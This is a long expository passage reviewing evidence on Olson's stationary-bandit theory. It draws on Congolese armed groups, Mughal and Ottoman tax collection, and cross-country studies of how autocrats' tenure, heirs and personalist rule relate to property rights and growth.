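Olson thought that subjects had good reason to be sincere when they said "long live the king". An heir whom the king cares about can lengthen his horizon enough to stop him plundering. Suppose that a king nets 25 coins a year and has a discount rate of 3 per cent. Each year he has a 2 per cent chance of being overthrown and a 5 per cent chance of dying. If he has no heir, his total hazard is 7 per cent and restraint is worth 250 coins, so he seizes the 300 coins' worth of capital. If he values his son's revenue as much as his own, his death no longer counts as a loss, so the hazard falls to 2 per cent and restraint is worth 500 coins. If he values it half as much, restraint is worth 333 coins, which is still enough to stop him seizing the capital.

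An heir should matter most to an old ruler. Clague and colleagues play down natural death as a limit on a ruler's horizon, noting that even an 80-year-old American man lives more than five more years on average. But in the example, a ruler with a little over five years left would plunder unless the capital would fetch far less than 300 coins.

A known heir can also prevent the fight over the throne that Hobbes feared. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate any institution strong enough to choose his successor, because it would also be strong enough to remove him, so when he dies nobody has the authority to decide who comes next. Olson argued that if everyone already expects the king's eldest son to inherit, that expectation can settle the succession. He thought this helped to explain why hereditary rule was so common, even though a king's son is almost certainly not the best person in the country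 to rule.

This solution has a weakness, because a recognised heir and every cousin with a claim have something to gain from the king's early death. Grossman cites a count by Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer in which the succession went seriously wrong for 18 of the 31 English monarchs between 1066 and 1702, usually because of a threat from within the king's extended family. Grossman adds that a family quarrel could replace the king and leave the same ruling elite in charge, so the elite may have been more secure than the king.

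## What happens when plunderers gain a lasting stake?

Changes in world mineral prices provide something close to a fair test, which the case of the Chinese warlords could not, because they alter what a plunderer can expect to gain from a place regardless of how he has behaved there. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups have fought over mines and villages since the wars of the late 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) uses two large price rises to study when such groups settle down and start collecting taxes.

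Nobody had kept records of what the groups did, so ten surveyors reconstructed the year-by-year history, from 1995 onward, of 411 mining sites and the 239 villages where the miners' families lived. The surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private, and compared the answers with those of local elders and people in the mining trade. The data therefore depend on people's memories, in some cases of events almost twenty years old.

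Some of the groups resemble small states. In 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. It took a census in each village and collected a monthly tax from 38,480 adults. It also punished theft, ran monopolies in beer and cigarettes, and set its 10 per cent tax on business turnover to compete with the Congolese state's rate.

### Coltan at the mine, gold in the village

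Coltan is an ore used in electronics. In 2000 Sony announced that the PlayStation 2 would be on sale by Christmas, and coltan processors rushed to buy the ore. The price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so a group with a roadblock on the path from the mine can see and tax almost all of it. The price rise made the mines worth fighting for and gave the winners a reason to stay. In 2000 the share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold districts.

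A day's gold mining yields between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, which miners hide and sometimes swallow, so armed groups can tax little of it at roadblocks. But miners and their families spend their earnings in their villages, on average ten hours' walk from the mine. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006, reaching up to six times its old level by 2012, and armed groups settled in those villages, where they taxed the food markets and charged miners for permission to work.

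Sánchez de la Sierra's 2018 version of the paper gives estimates based on the logarithm of the US price. Scaled to a sixfold price rise, roughly what each mineral went through, they imply these changes in percentage points:

| What an armed group does | Coltan price rises sixfold | Gold price rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the mine | +13 | +9 (unclear) |
| Taxes ore leaving the mine | +11 | −7 (unclear) |
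| Charges miners to enter | +2 (unclear) | +7 (weak evidence) |
| Controls the village | +7 (unclear) | +22 |
| Protects the village | +4 (unclear) | +27 |

"Unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance, so the data don't rule out that some groups settled at gold mines too.

The groups' choice of coltan mines supports the explanation. Traders fly coltan out because the roads are so bad, and groups settled mainly at mines near an airstrip, where the ore was worth most to whoever taxed it. Distance from an airstrip made no difference for gold.

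The gold result is less certain. The groups that responded to the gold price were largely units of the Congolese army running illegal protection rackets, which had arrived only a year or two before the price rose sharply. Leaving them out weakens the effect. Sánchez de la Sierra's *Bandits or states?*, an early report on the first 140 villages, found no sign that armed groups stayed longer in gold villages when the price rose.

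### Did the villagers gain?

Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive because the groom's family pays a bride price) and the number of people moving into the village. Compared with having no group in control, households gained under militias and Congolese army units, but not under outside groups, most of which represented foreign ethnic groups. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under an army unit. (A standard deviation measures how widely the index typically varies.) Under an outside group it was 0.07 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

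Armed groups may pick villages that are already getting richer. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement under which the militias and the largest outside group left most of their territory for reasons that had little to do with any one village. In this test, a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, and the outside group still had no clear effect. The evidence for the army units is weaker because they came too late for this test. Sánchez de la Sierra's 2017 summary of the research reported gains only under popular militias.

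In the peace-agreement test, militia control clearly increased only one part of the index, the number of people moving in. Cattle purchases hardly changed, and the increase in weddings could have been chance. People who move to a militia's village in wartime may be looking for safety, a benefit that Olson's theory predicts, so their arrival doesn't necessarily mean the village was growing richer.

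The outside groups are a problem for any simple version of the theory. They account for 37 per cent of the 615 periods in which an armed group controlled a village, more than any other type. They collected taxes, and they ran a court and a tax office in a village in about 70 per cent of the years they controlled it. They had a stake in what the villagers produced, yet the villagers were no better off. Olson could reply that a stationary bandit may increase production and then take the whole increase, as the ruler with a fixed levy does in theory.

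Sánchez de la Sierra explains the gains by suggesting that some groups care about the population as well as their revenue. The gains came from larger regional militias, which households saw as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for outside groups. The explanation would fit better if the gains had come from the village militias, which local people formed to defend themselves and which households saw as legitimate in 75 per cent of cases. Goodwill may be part of the answer, but the survey gives little reason to think that the regional militias had much more of it than the outsiders.

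High coltan prices also made groups govern less, and those in villages near coltan mines dismantled their tax offices and courts. When each organisation is compared only with itself, a sixfold rise in the coltan price made a village about 14 percentage points less likely to have either, while the same rise in the gold price made a tax office about 16 points more likely. Each group had a limited number of men, and when coltan was expensive they brought in more money at a roadblock by the mine than in a village office. The groups had more to gain from staying but less need of the villagers. This problem is far larger for rulers whose income comes from oil or other rents.

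### Losing the tax and losing the village

When the price of a mineral rises, the mine yields more tax, but rivals also have more reason to attack it, so its holder can expect to keep it for less time. For this reason, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, including Sánchez de la Sierra himself, say in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2024) that the price study does not test Olson's claim about time horizons. Two later events in the same region help to separate these two effects.

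A law passed by the US Congress in July 2010 reduced what armed groups in Congo could tax but did not drive the groups out. It required companies on the US stock market to trace their minerals and declare whether their purchases had funded conflict in Congo. Many companies stopped buying tin, tungsten and tantalum (the metal in coltan) from the region, though smugglers could still get gold out. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, applied Olson's theory to this embargo and found that the embargo made the looting of civilians at least 143 per cent more likely. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, added three years of data and increased the number of mining sites from 659 to 2,282. They estimated that looting rose by 51 per cent in areas with an average number of gold mines.

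Both results suggest that a group with nothing left to tax goes back to robbery even if nobody has attacked it. But the embargo also put miners out of work, and some of them turned to crime. At about the same time, Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three provinces for six months. Groups that had lost their coltan income went to fight over gold mines, so the embargo also made the holders of those mines less secure.

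The second event was an army operation that ended an armed group's control of villages without changing how taxable they were. Since 2005 the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel force, had controlled much of Basile, a remote chiefdom in the province of South Kivu. It collected a poll tax in 94 per cent of its villages, and the average household paid about $65 a year. These villages were attacked about half as often as others. The FDLR pillaged villages that it did not control.

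In 2009 the Congolese government sent the army against the FDLR, with United Nations support, as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province. The heavily outnumbered rebels withdrew into the nearby forest, where they could raid the villages but not tax them. Before the operation, the FDLR attacked about 7 per cent of these villages each year. Henn and colleagues estimate that the operation raised this figure by 24 percentage points, with pillage accounting for about nine tenths of the increase. A villager explained that armed men who don't hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

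The raiders did not single out officials or the families of chiefs, which is evidence against revenge as the motive. They used informers to find the richer households and avoided villages where soldiers were present. They may also have robbed because they had lost their income, but that alone should have led them to rob any village within reach, and attacks did not increase in the villages from which the FDLR was still collecting regularly.

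Taxing a village could be more profitable than pillaging it even over a short horizon. An average pillage brought in about $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month. A group that expected to keep a village for more than 3.7 months therefore did better by taxing it, even if one pillage would have ended all future taxes. This threshold is far below the 19 years in the example of the ruler who could seize his country's capital, because raiders in Basile could carry off less than four months' worth of revenue. An earlier version of the study, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues' *On the Ends of the State*, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they can count on stealing over a long horizon, but by these figures one growing season would be long enough.

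After the FDLR left the villages, soldiers and officials taxed households at a lower rate, and the average household's yearly losses to taxes and theft combined fell by about $24. But the share of villages where a rape occurred in a given year rose from 4 to 14 per cent, and the share with a kidnapping rose from 6 to 30 per cent. Raiders often kidnapped men to make them carry the loot. The rise in violence lasted four or five years, until the army fully controlled the area and the FDLR moved away.

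This is the best evidence so far that the same people behave differently when they lose a lasting stake. It does not quite confirm Olson's claim that rulers who expect to lose power plunder while they still hold it. The FDLR plundered these villages after losing them, and attacks did not increase in the years before the operation.

A group can also give up its villages without plundering them if it gets something in return. Under the 2003 peace agreement, rebels received posts in the national army. The share of villages under their control fell from 90 per cent to less than 10 within three years, and violence there fell too. However, the number of armed groups then grew, and several demanded army posts of their own. Henn and colleagues suspect that these groups had learned from the agreement that rebellion brought rewards.

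### Tax collectors whose terms changed

A ruler who expects to stay in power may still depend on officials who expect to move on soon. The Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India in the seventeenth century, paid their officers by assigning them the taxes of a district. They moved each officer to a new district every few years so that he could not build up a local following. The French physician François Bernier, who lived in India from the late 1650s, thought this was ruining the country. He argued that an officer who might lose his district at any moment would not spend money on it, and would take as much as he could from the peasants while he held it.

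Bernier was also making a case to Louis XIV's minister Colbert against royal ownership of all land. Historians now think he was wrong to say that the Mughal emperor owned all the land, since many landholders and peasants had hereditary rights. Irfan Habib nevertheless accepted the point about rotation in *The Agrarian System of Mughal India* (1963), and argued that overtaxed peasants fled or rebelled until the empire broke down. Later regional studies, such as Muzaffar Alam's work on Awadh and Punjab, found farming and trade growing in places where Habib's account would predict decline. Rotation probably encouraged officers to take what they could, but the hereditary landholders stayed put and had reasons to resist them.

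The Ottoman Empire tried the opposite policy. It sold the right to collect many of its taxes to private tax farmers, who paid a fixed sum and kept whatever they collected above it. Balla and Johnson (2009), in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, describe leases of one to three years that the sultan could cancel whenever somebody offered more. In 1618 the salt works at Salonica passed through four partnerships within a year. From 1695 the sultan sold leases for life instead, because he needed money for his war with the Habsburgs. Historians usually add that he also hoped collectors with life terms would look after the villages that paid them, which is close to Olson's reasoning.

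The new leases were less secure than they looked. In 1714 the sultan took them back in most provinces, and in 1717 he restored them at prices nearly 50 per cent higher. Many holders then broke the terms by passing their farms to their heirs instead of returning them to the state, and some stopped sending revenue to Istanbul. The government responded with confiscations, and in 1793 Sultan Selim III cancelled the life leases and went back to short ones. Balla and Johnson blame this breakdown for falling revenue, although *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective* also points to difficult terrain, long distances and the small number of towns.

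French tax farmers had leases of only six years, but from the 1680s they held them through a single company that lent the king large sums and could refuse to lend more. Between 1681 and the revolution of 1789 they lost the right to collect taxes only once, for about four years. A French collector could therefore look further ahead than an Ottoman collector with a lease for life. Balla and Johnson do not claim that this made French taxation more efficient. Their evidence, which concerns contracts and lease prices, cannot show whether peasants in either country did better under collectors who expected to stay.

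## Do rulers who last govern better?

Researchers who compare many countries cannot observe how long a ruler expects to stay in power, so they use substitutes they can measure. Some count the years a ruler has already held power. Others use his age, whether he inherited his position, or how long the regime has existed. Each can misrepresent a ruler's expectations in a different way.

### Coups come early

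Olson worked on one of the earliest tests with Clague and others. In their data from 1948 to 1982, the risk of a coup attempt fell from 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year to 20 per cent in his second, and was usually below 10 per cent after the sixth. At those rates, about 54 per cent of new autocrats would get through two years without an attempt.

They explained the decline by what army officers expect of one another. An officer obeys an autocrat mainly because he expects the other officers to. Nobody can be sure of that just after a seizure of power, but after ten years of obedience everyone takes it for granted. If this is right, a ruler who has lasted a long time can expect to last longer still, and Olson's theory predicts that property will be safer under him than under a newcomer.

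### Cash or a bank account

Clague and colleagues measured the safety of property in six ways. The most original is *contract-intensive money*, the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of holding as cash. A deposit is worth having only if the bank will pay it back, which requires courts that make borrowers repay the bank and a government that leaves deposits alone. People who doubt they will get their money back hold cash. The share also rises when banking becomes cheaper or a country gets richer, so the calculation adjusts for the date and income per head.

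The other five measures were two sets of ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, bankers' ratings of the risk that a government would default, how fast the currency lost value, and the extra price of foreign currency on the black market. The data covered 1969 to 1990 at most and left out most communist countries.

When Clague and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, all six measures improved with an autocrat's years in power, five of them clearly. The improvements were modest. The share of money in banks rose by 2.1 percentage points between an autocrat's second and tenth years, and by 3.4 points between his second and twenty-fifth. Over those 23 years, one investor rating rose by about 1.5 points on a 16-point scale and the other by 1.3 points on a 50-point scale.

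In estimates from a comparison between countries, a country with an income of $2,500 a head had 73 per cent of its money in banks under an autocrat in his second year, 75 per cent under one in his twenty-fifth, and 81 per cent in a democracy that had lasted 25 years. However, the autocrat in his twenty-fifth year scored slightly higher than the 25-year-old democracy on both investor ratings.

Investor ratings are the weakest part of this evidence. A firm that advises investors may rate a country higher simply because the same man has run it for fifteen years, in which case the rating can't be used to test whether rulers who last govern better. Bank deposits and black-market prices are better evidence because they record what people did with their own money.

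Consistent with Olson's theory, an autocrat's years in power mattered most when he faced the fewest constraints. Among autocrats who had to deal with a partly effective legislature, only the share of money in banks still clearly improved with time in power. A democratic leader's years in office made no consistent difference to property rights, presumably because courts protected property whoever was in charge.

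### The trouble with counting past years

Coup attempts could become rarer the longer rulers stay in power, even if no ruler became safer. Suppose that 100 men seize power in different countries. Fifty are clumsy and have a 40 per cent chance of falling each year, and fifty are skilful and have a 5 per cent chance. The average risk in the first year is 22.5 per cent. After five years, about 4 clumsy rulers and 39 skilful ones remain, and the average risk has dropped to 8 per cent, although each survivor faces the same risk as on his first day. If skilful rulers also protect property better, property will look safer under rulers who have lasted, even though their time horizons have no effect on it.

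Clague and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by taking into account how many years each autocrat eventually ruled, as a stand-in for his skill. Two men who each ruled for twenty years then count as equally skilful, and the analysis compares the early and late parts of their rule. Property was still safer in the later years on five of the six measures, but the difference was clear on only three.

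Cause and effect could also run the other way, with safe property making the country richer and the ruler harder to remove. To check, they tested whether a ruler's time in power as of the following year explained property rights better than the figure for the previous year, and it did not. But the test had little chance of detecting reverse causation, because the following year's figure is just the current year's plus one unless the ruler falls.

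Another bias works against Olson's theory. A frightened ruler may confiscate property to pay his soldiers and so stay in power. He then appears in the data as a long-serving autocrat with poor property rights, which makes long rule look worse than it otherwise would.

In 58 countries in Africa and the Near East, long service does not seem to have made rulers any safer. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that between 1960 and 2009 roughly 89 per cent of rulers remained in office each year, however long they had already served. At that rate, a ruler could expect to last about nine more years. The figure covers every way of leaving office, including death and electoral defeat, so coups may still have become less likely the longer a ruler stayed in power.

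In the running example, a ruler with a hazard of 11 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent would seize his country's capital if it fetched more than about 179 coins. If the hazard was constant, many of these rulers never became secure enough to give up plunder, and we can infer almost nothing about their time horizons from how long they had served.

### Growth under rulers who stay for decades

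Papaioannou and van Zanden studied whether economies suffer when rulers stay too long. Their sample included 40 leaders who held office for more than twenty years, 12 of them for more than thirty. After allowing for investment, schooling, trade and each country's income in 1960, they found that each extra year a ruler had been in office was associated with annual growth 0.13 percentage points lower. If growth fell at that rate for twenty years, it would end up 2.6 points lower than when the ruler took office, a drop larger than the sample's average growth rate of about 1.6 per cent a year. Income would be roughly 22 per cent lower than if growth had stayed at its first-year pace.

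Inflation also rose with a ruler's years in office, and political institutions became less democratic. Twenty to twenty-five years under one ruler was associated with a fall of about one point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. The effect on growth did not appear in oil-producing countries and was mostly absent in countries with a long history as states.

A bad economy helps to bring rulers down, so those who survive for decades should tend to have better economies. This bias would make long rule look good for growth. Papaioannou and van Zanden found the opposite despite it, which strengthens their result. A more serious weakness is that their sample mixes autocrats with elected presidents, who leave office for different reasons.

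It is also unclear whether this result counts against Olson. In the 2012 version of their paper, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that a dictator's time horizon shrinks as he ages, so that a stationary bandit gradually becomes a roving one. On that reading, thirty years in power suggests a short horizon, whereas Clague and colleagues take it to suggest a long one. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), instead attributes the result to poor information and the effects of power on a ruler's personality. The growth figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

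Grier and Munger (2006), in *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth*, found that growth in autocracies rose quickly over a regime's first twenty years, levelled off, and began to fall after about thirty-five. They used data on 134 countries from 1950 to 2003, including many autocracies that earlier studies had left out. Growth was almost a percentage point slower under a new autocracy than under a new government of any other kind. Autocracies had nearly caught up after thirty years, and then fell behind again. In other countries, growth kept rising slowly for about a century.

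They measured the age of the regime, which can keep increasing when one ruler hands over to another. A 35-year-old autocracy may have had one ruler or five, so the peak at 35 years is not direct evidence of how long any one ruler should stay.

The main weakness is that Grier and Munger did not compare each country with itself over time. A country with good ports and a long-established civil service may have both a durable regime and a growing economy, and they would attribute the growth to the regime's durability. They avoided within-country comparisons because these give no information about the effect of autocracy in countries that were always or never autocracies. That is a fair reason when comparing autocracies with other governments, but it doesn't justify the same method for measuring the effect of a regime's age, because every regime gets older. They also left out about 210 years of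 transition between regimes, when economies often do badly, so their estimates probably miss part of the cost of a regime's collapse.

### Old age and heirs

A ruler's age is in one respect a better guide to his horizon than his years in power, because an 80-year-old has little time left whether he seized power last year or thirty years ago. Research by Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau, cited by Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, finds that economic growth declines as autocrats get older. A shorter horizon is one possible reason. If it is the correct one, Clague and colleagues were too quick to play down natural death. But growth may also decline because old rulers fall ill, lose energy and rely on advisers they chose decades ago. An old ruler with a trusted heir should still have a long horizon, so comparing old rulers with and without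 such heirs would help separate these explanations.

The evidence on hereditary rule fits Olson's theory fairly well. Millemaci and colleagues report that Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol found in 2017 that growth was higher under hereditary leaders, but only where other institutions did little to constrain them. This matches the finding that an autocrat's years in power matter most when he faces few constraints.

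Only 6.4 per cent of the leaders in Besley and Reynal-Querol's sample were hereditary, so the result depends on a small group. Families who kept a throne may also have ruled unusually peaceful or well-organised countries.

*Property Rights in Dictatorships* (2013), by Carl Henrik Knutsen and Hanne Fjelde, similarly found that monarchies protected property better than military or party regimes did. Here too there are few independent cases, because many of the monarchs who still hold real power rule neighbouring, oil-rich states on the Persian Gulf. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from having an heir and how much from oil, foreign protection or a small population.

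### One man or a party

In some autocracies, the ruler's own prospects are a poor guide to how long the ruling group expects to stay in power. While the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) dominated Mexico, each president was limited to a single six-year term, but the party's leading figures could expect to govern for far longer. Clague and colleagues therefore also counted how long each ruling group had held power. In Egypt, they treated Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak as members of one group. Grouping leaders took some judgement, since they had to decide whether each new leader represented a sharp break with the last. When they compared each country with itself over time, the group's years in power had a larger effect than the individual ruler's on five of the six measures of property rights, all except the rate at which the currency lost value.

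Researchers have more recently studied how much a party or other institution can restrain the ruler. In a *personalist autocracy*, one person or a tiny group holds power unchecked by a party, army or legislature. In an *institutionalised autocracy*, a party, army, legislature or dynasty limits the leader and outlasts him. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared both kinds with democracies between 1960 and 2010. In the raw figures, democracies grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.3 per cent and personalist autocracies by 1.4 per cent. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 per cent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

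They then compared each country with itself over time, allowing for its income in the previous four years because regimes often change after economic slumps. By one measure of personal rule, a country that went from an institutionalised to a personalist autocracy had GDP per head about 1 per cent lower in the first year. They found no reliable difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies.

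The result depends on how one identifies a personalist autocracy. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures, and only two showed clearly slower growth under personal rule. A third pointed the same way but was inconclusive, and the other three showed no effect. The measures also agree poorly. Most correlations between them are around 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they differ on whether Mao's China and the Shah's Iran count as personalist. The evidence that personal rule slows growth is therefore suggestive, but easy to overstate.

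The measure linked to the largest shortfall in growth comes from the political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner. It reflects how many posts the ruler holds, whether his close relatives hold political office, and how free he is from control by the army or a party. A ruler with a high score has few rivals left inside the state. Countries under such rulers grew more slowly, which suggests that getting rid of rivals is not enough to make a ruler far-sighted.

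This is evidence against the claim that secure rulers stop plundering, but it is not decisive. A ruler without checks may still expect to fall, and Blattman and colleagues note that personalist rulers may have shorter time horizons than others. The measure also counts relatives in office as a sign of personal rule. A king who makes his son a minister therefore scores as more personalist, although Olson would expect the son to lengthen the king's time horizon.

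Personalist autocracies also had lower private investment than institutionalised ones by Gandhi and Sumner's measure, as one would expect if owners feared confiscation. The other measure that showed a clear penalty counts the branches of government that can veto a policy change. By that measure, private investment was no lower, but fewer children went to school and more died young.

Blattman and colleagues also checked whether the penalty for personal rule came from leaders staying in office too long. Controlling for a leader's years in office hardly changed the penalty. The effect of an extra year was close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive.

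### Fast growth without benevolence

South Korea, Singapore and China all grew very fast during long periods of autocracy. One possible explanation is that some autocrats care about their people's long-term welfare. Olson's explanation is that a self-interested autocrat can gain from a richer country. Millemaci and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at what governments did besides producing growth. They assumed that a benevolent ruler would care about schools and clinics for their own sake.

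The score for long-term benevolence combines six expert ratings. Three cover whether public spending benefits everyone or only favoured groups, and whether good basic schooling and health care reach everyone. The other three cover whether political leaders give reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments when they argue for important policies. The data cover 861 country-decades (one country over one decade) between 1960 and 2019.

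Growth varied almost twice as widely among autocracies as among democracies, but benevolence showed no similar pattern of extreme successes and failures. Whatever benevolence score one picks, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored above it. In every decade, democracies were on average at least 0.85 standard deviations more benevolent than autocracies, even after allowing for other differences between the countries. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers of the 2010s. Turkmenistan, Bangladesh and Cambodia were among the twenty lowest, although their economies grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

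Half of the ratings favour democracies almost by definition, since a government that faces elections and a free press has to give reasons and answer its critics. Most of the results held when Millemaci and colleagues used a smaller set of ratings, so the choice of ratings probably does not explain the whole gap. They do not report how long any of the autocrats had ruled or expected to rule, so the study cannot show whether secure autocrats are more benevolent than insecure ones.

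These findings are consistent with Olson's theory that rulers with long horizons who want more revenue can produce fast growth. They count against the idea that the fast-growing autocracies had unusually kind rulers.

An autocrat can also easily get credit for growth that he did not cause. If 1,000 rulers had no effect on their economies, a statistical test with a 5 per cent error rate would still identify about 25 as unusually good and 25 as unusually bad. In *How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (2020), Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali looked for unusually good or bad autocrats between 1858 and 2010. They found no more autocrats who seemed to raise growth than chance would produce, but more who seemed to reduce it. Most of the apparent successes had taken over economies that were already growing well.

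Individual autocrats do seem to matter, however. Millemaci and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died in office. Such deaths are a useful test because their timing has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. The change was larger where the autocrat had faced few constraints.

### Which results conflict?

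Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things. A regime can outlast many of its rulers, so its age doesn't show how long any one of them held power. Property can also become safer without the economy growing faster.

| Study | Sample | What it compares | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clague and colleagues | Mostly non-communist autocracies, 1969–1990 | One ruler's years in power | Share of money in banks rises 2.1 points between years 2 and 10 | Rulers who last may simply be more skilful |
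| Grier and Munger | 134 countries, 1950–2003 | Age of the regime | Growth in autocracies rises for about 35 years, then falls | Does not compare each country with itself |
| Papaioannou and van Zanden | 58 countries in Africa and the Near East, 1960–2009 | One ruler's years in office | Growth falls 0.13 points with each extra year | Mixes autocrats with elected leaders |
| Blattman and colleagues | Up to 175 countries, 1960–2010 | Personalist and institutionalised autocracies | GDP per head about 1% lower in the first year of personal rule | Clear on only two of six measures |
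| Millemaci and colleagues | 861 country-decades, 1960–2019 | Democracies and autocracies | Democracies at least 0.85 standard deviations more benevolent | Relies on expert ratings and ignores tenure |

The results on inflation conflict. Clague and colleagues found that the currency lost value more slowly the longer an autocrat had ruled, while Papaioannou and van Zanden found that inflation rose with a ruler's years in office. Both studies counted the years of individual rulers, and their periods overlap, but some of the difference may come from the countries and dates they chose. For example, Clague and colleagues' data end in 1990, long before Zimbabwe's worst inflation.

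The findings may also differ because the studies counted years in power differently. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of a ruler's years in power, which makes the change from year 1 to year 5 count as much as that from year 5 to year 25. Papaioannou and van Zanden counted every year equally, so rulers who stayed for decades had much more influence on their result. If rulers tend to improve over their first few years and get worse after twenty, both findings could be right. Papaioannou and van Zanden tried to fit such a curve to growth, but they could not separate the early effect from the late one with their data.

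This also limits what we can conclude from the results on property rights. If most of the improvement comes early, it comes in the same years that coup attempts become much rarer, which fits the claim that frightened rulers plunder. We could infer much less from it about a ruler who has already been safe for twenty years. But using the logarithm assumes that improvement slows over time, so the estimates cannot show when it stops.

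Studies of growth disagree mostly about where long rule does harm. When Papaioannou and van Zanden added Latin America to their sample, the estimated harm from each extra year of rule shrank from 0.13 points to 0.09, and their published version describes the effect as particularly strong in young states and in Africa and the Near East. Blattman and colleagues found almost no effect across the world as a whole. These findings do not support the conclusion that long-serving rulers generally damage their economies. They also provide no good evidence that keeping the same ruler for longer raises growth, although Olson's theory suggests that safer property should lead to more investment.

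The studies also appear to conflict over political parties. Papaioannou and van Zanden found that long rule harmed growth most in single-party states, while Blattman and colleagues found that autocracies with strong institutions, including ruling parties, grew about as fast as democracies. The findings may differ because the studies classify regimes differently. Papaioannou and van Zanden grouped personalist regimes with monarchies and put single-party states in a separate category. But a single-party state can also be personalist. Mobutu's Zaire had only one legal party for most of his rule, and Blattman and colleagues give it as an example of a personalist dictatorship. Which category such a country belongs in depends on whether the party could ever overrule its leader.

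## Why might a secure ruler still govern badly?

In McGuire and Olson's model, the autocrat holds power forever without having to do anything to keep it, and nobody can use what he builds to threaten him. Real rulers may have to choose between staying in power and letting the country prosper. A selfish ruler who faces that choice can govern badly even if he is patient and has already ruled for decades.

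### Roads that rebels could use

The political economist James Robinson argues that patience can make a ruler build less. His paper *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) models a country with two groups. The group in power, the elite, receives a share of national income and decides how much to spend on public goods such as roads. Roads raise output, but they also help the other group organise, so spending more on them makes the elite more likely to lose power.

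The elite stops spending when the last coin brings in only as much as it costs:

elite's share of the extra output = 1 + β × (extra chance of falling) × (what the elite loses by falling)

Here β is the weight the elite gives to next year, close to one if it is patient and close to zero if it isn't. Without the last term, this is McGuire and Olson's reciprocal rule. The last term makes each coin cost more than one coin, and patience increases this term in two ways. A patient elite has a higher β, and it also has more to lose by losing power, because it gives more weight to the years it would have ruled.

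Suppose a ruler nets 25 coins a year, has a discount rate of 3 per cent and faces a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year. His position is worth 500 coins to him. A road would cost 10 coins, last a year and bring in 15 coins in tax, but raise his chance of falling that year by 2 percentage points. The added danger costs him about 10 coins, twice his profit on the road, so he doesn't build it. A ruler with a discount rate of 23 per cent values the same position at 100 coins. The added danger costs him about 2 coins, so he builds the road.

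Most roads last longer than a year, which gives patient rulers a reason to build them. If a road brought in 2 coins every year and the danger passed after the first year, the road would be worth about 40 coins in tax to the patient ruler, and he would build it. But if the road permanently raised his hazard from 2 to 3 per cent, he would collect 27 coins a year and his position would be worth 450 coins, less than before he built it. Robinson adds lasting public goods to his model and finds both effects, but leaves the question of which is larger to evidence.

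The other group could in principle solve the problem by promising, in return for the roads, to leave the elite in power or to compensate it after taking over. But nobody could hold the group to that promise once it was strong enough to take power.

Robinson's main example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997. Income per head shrank during his rule. According to a 1979 article that Robinson cites, only 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road that existed at independence remained. Robinson argues that Mobutu wanted the country fragmented and thought good roads would help people organise against him. Bad roads also slow a ruler's own troops, but Mobutu kept his army weak because a strong one might have overthrown him.

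The loss of the roads doesn't prove this motive. Zaire had been through a civil war before Mobutu took over, and in the 1970s he set aside 17 to 22 per cent of the government budget for his own use, which left less for repairs. Outright refusals to build are better evidence. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, always refused to pave the road between the country's two largest cities. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, avoided building roads that would have connected remote villages to the modern economy.

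Robinson's cases also count against the idea that rulers hold back when they own much of the economy. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy by the end of their rule in 1979. In the running example, a share that large is enough for full restraint. Yet income per head had grown by only 0.8 per cent a year under them, the slowest rate in Latin America. Trujillo controlled about 85 per cent of his country's economy. Robinson argues that such a ruler would lose his estates along with his office, so the more he owns, the more he fears any change that might bring him down. But a few notorious cases cannot show how rulers with large estates usually behave.

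It is also hard to know how safe these men felt. Robinson admits that a ruler who lasted for decades may have expected to fall at any moment and survived by luck. He judges from the history that the Somozas, and the Duvalier family in Haiti, were secure for many years. Mobutu's security is more doubtful, because rebels invaded his main mining province in 1977 and again in 1978, and he needed foreign troops to drive them out.

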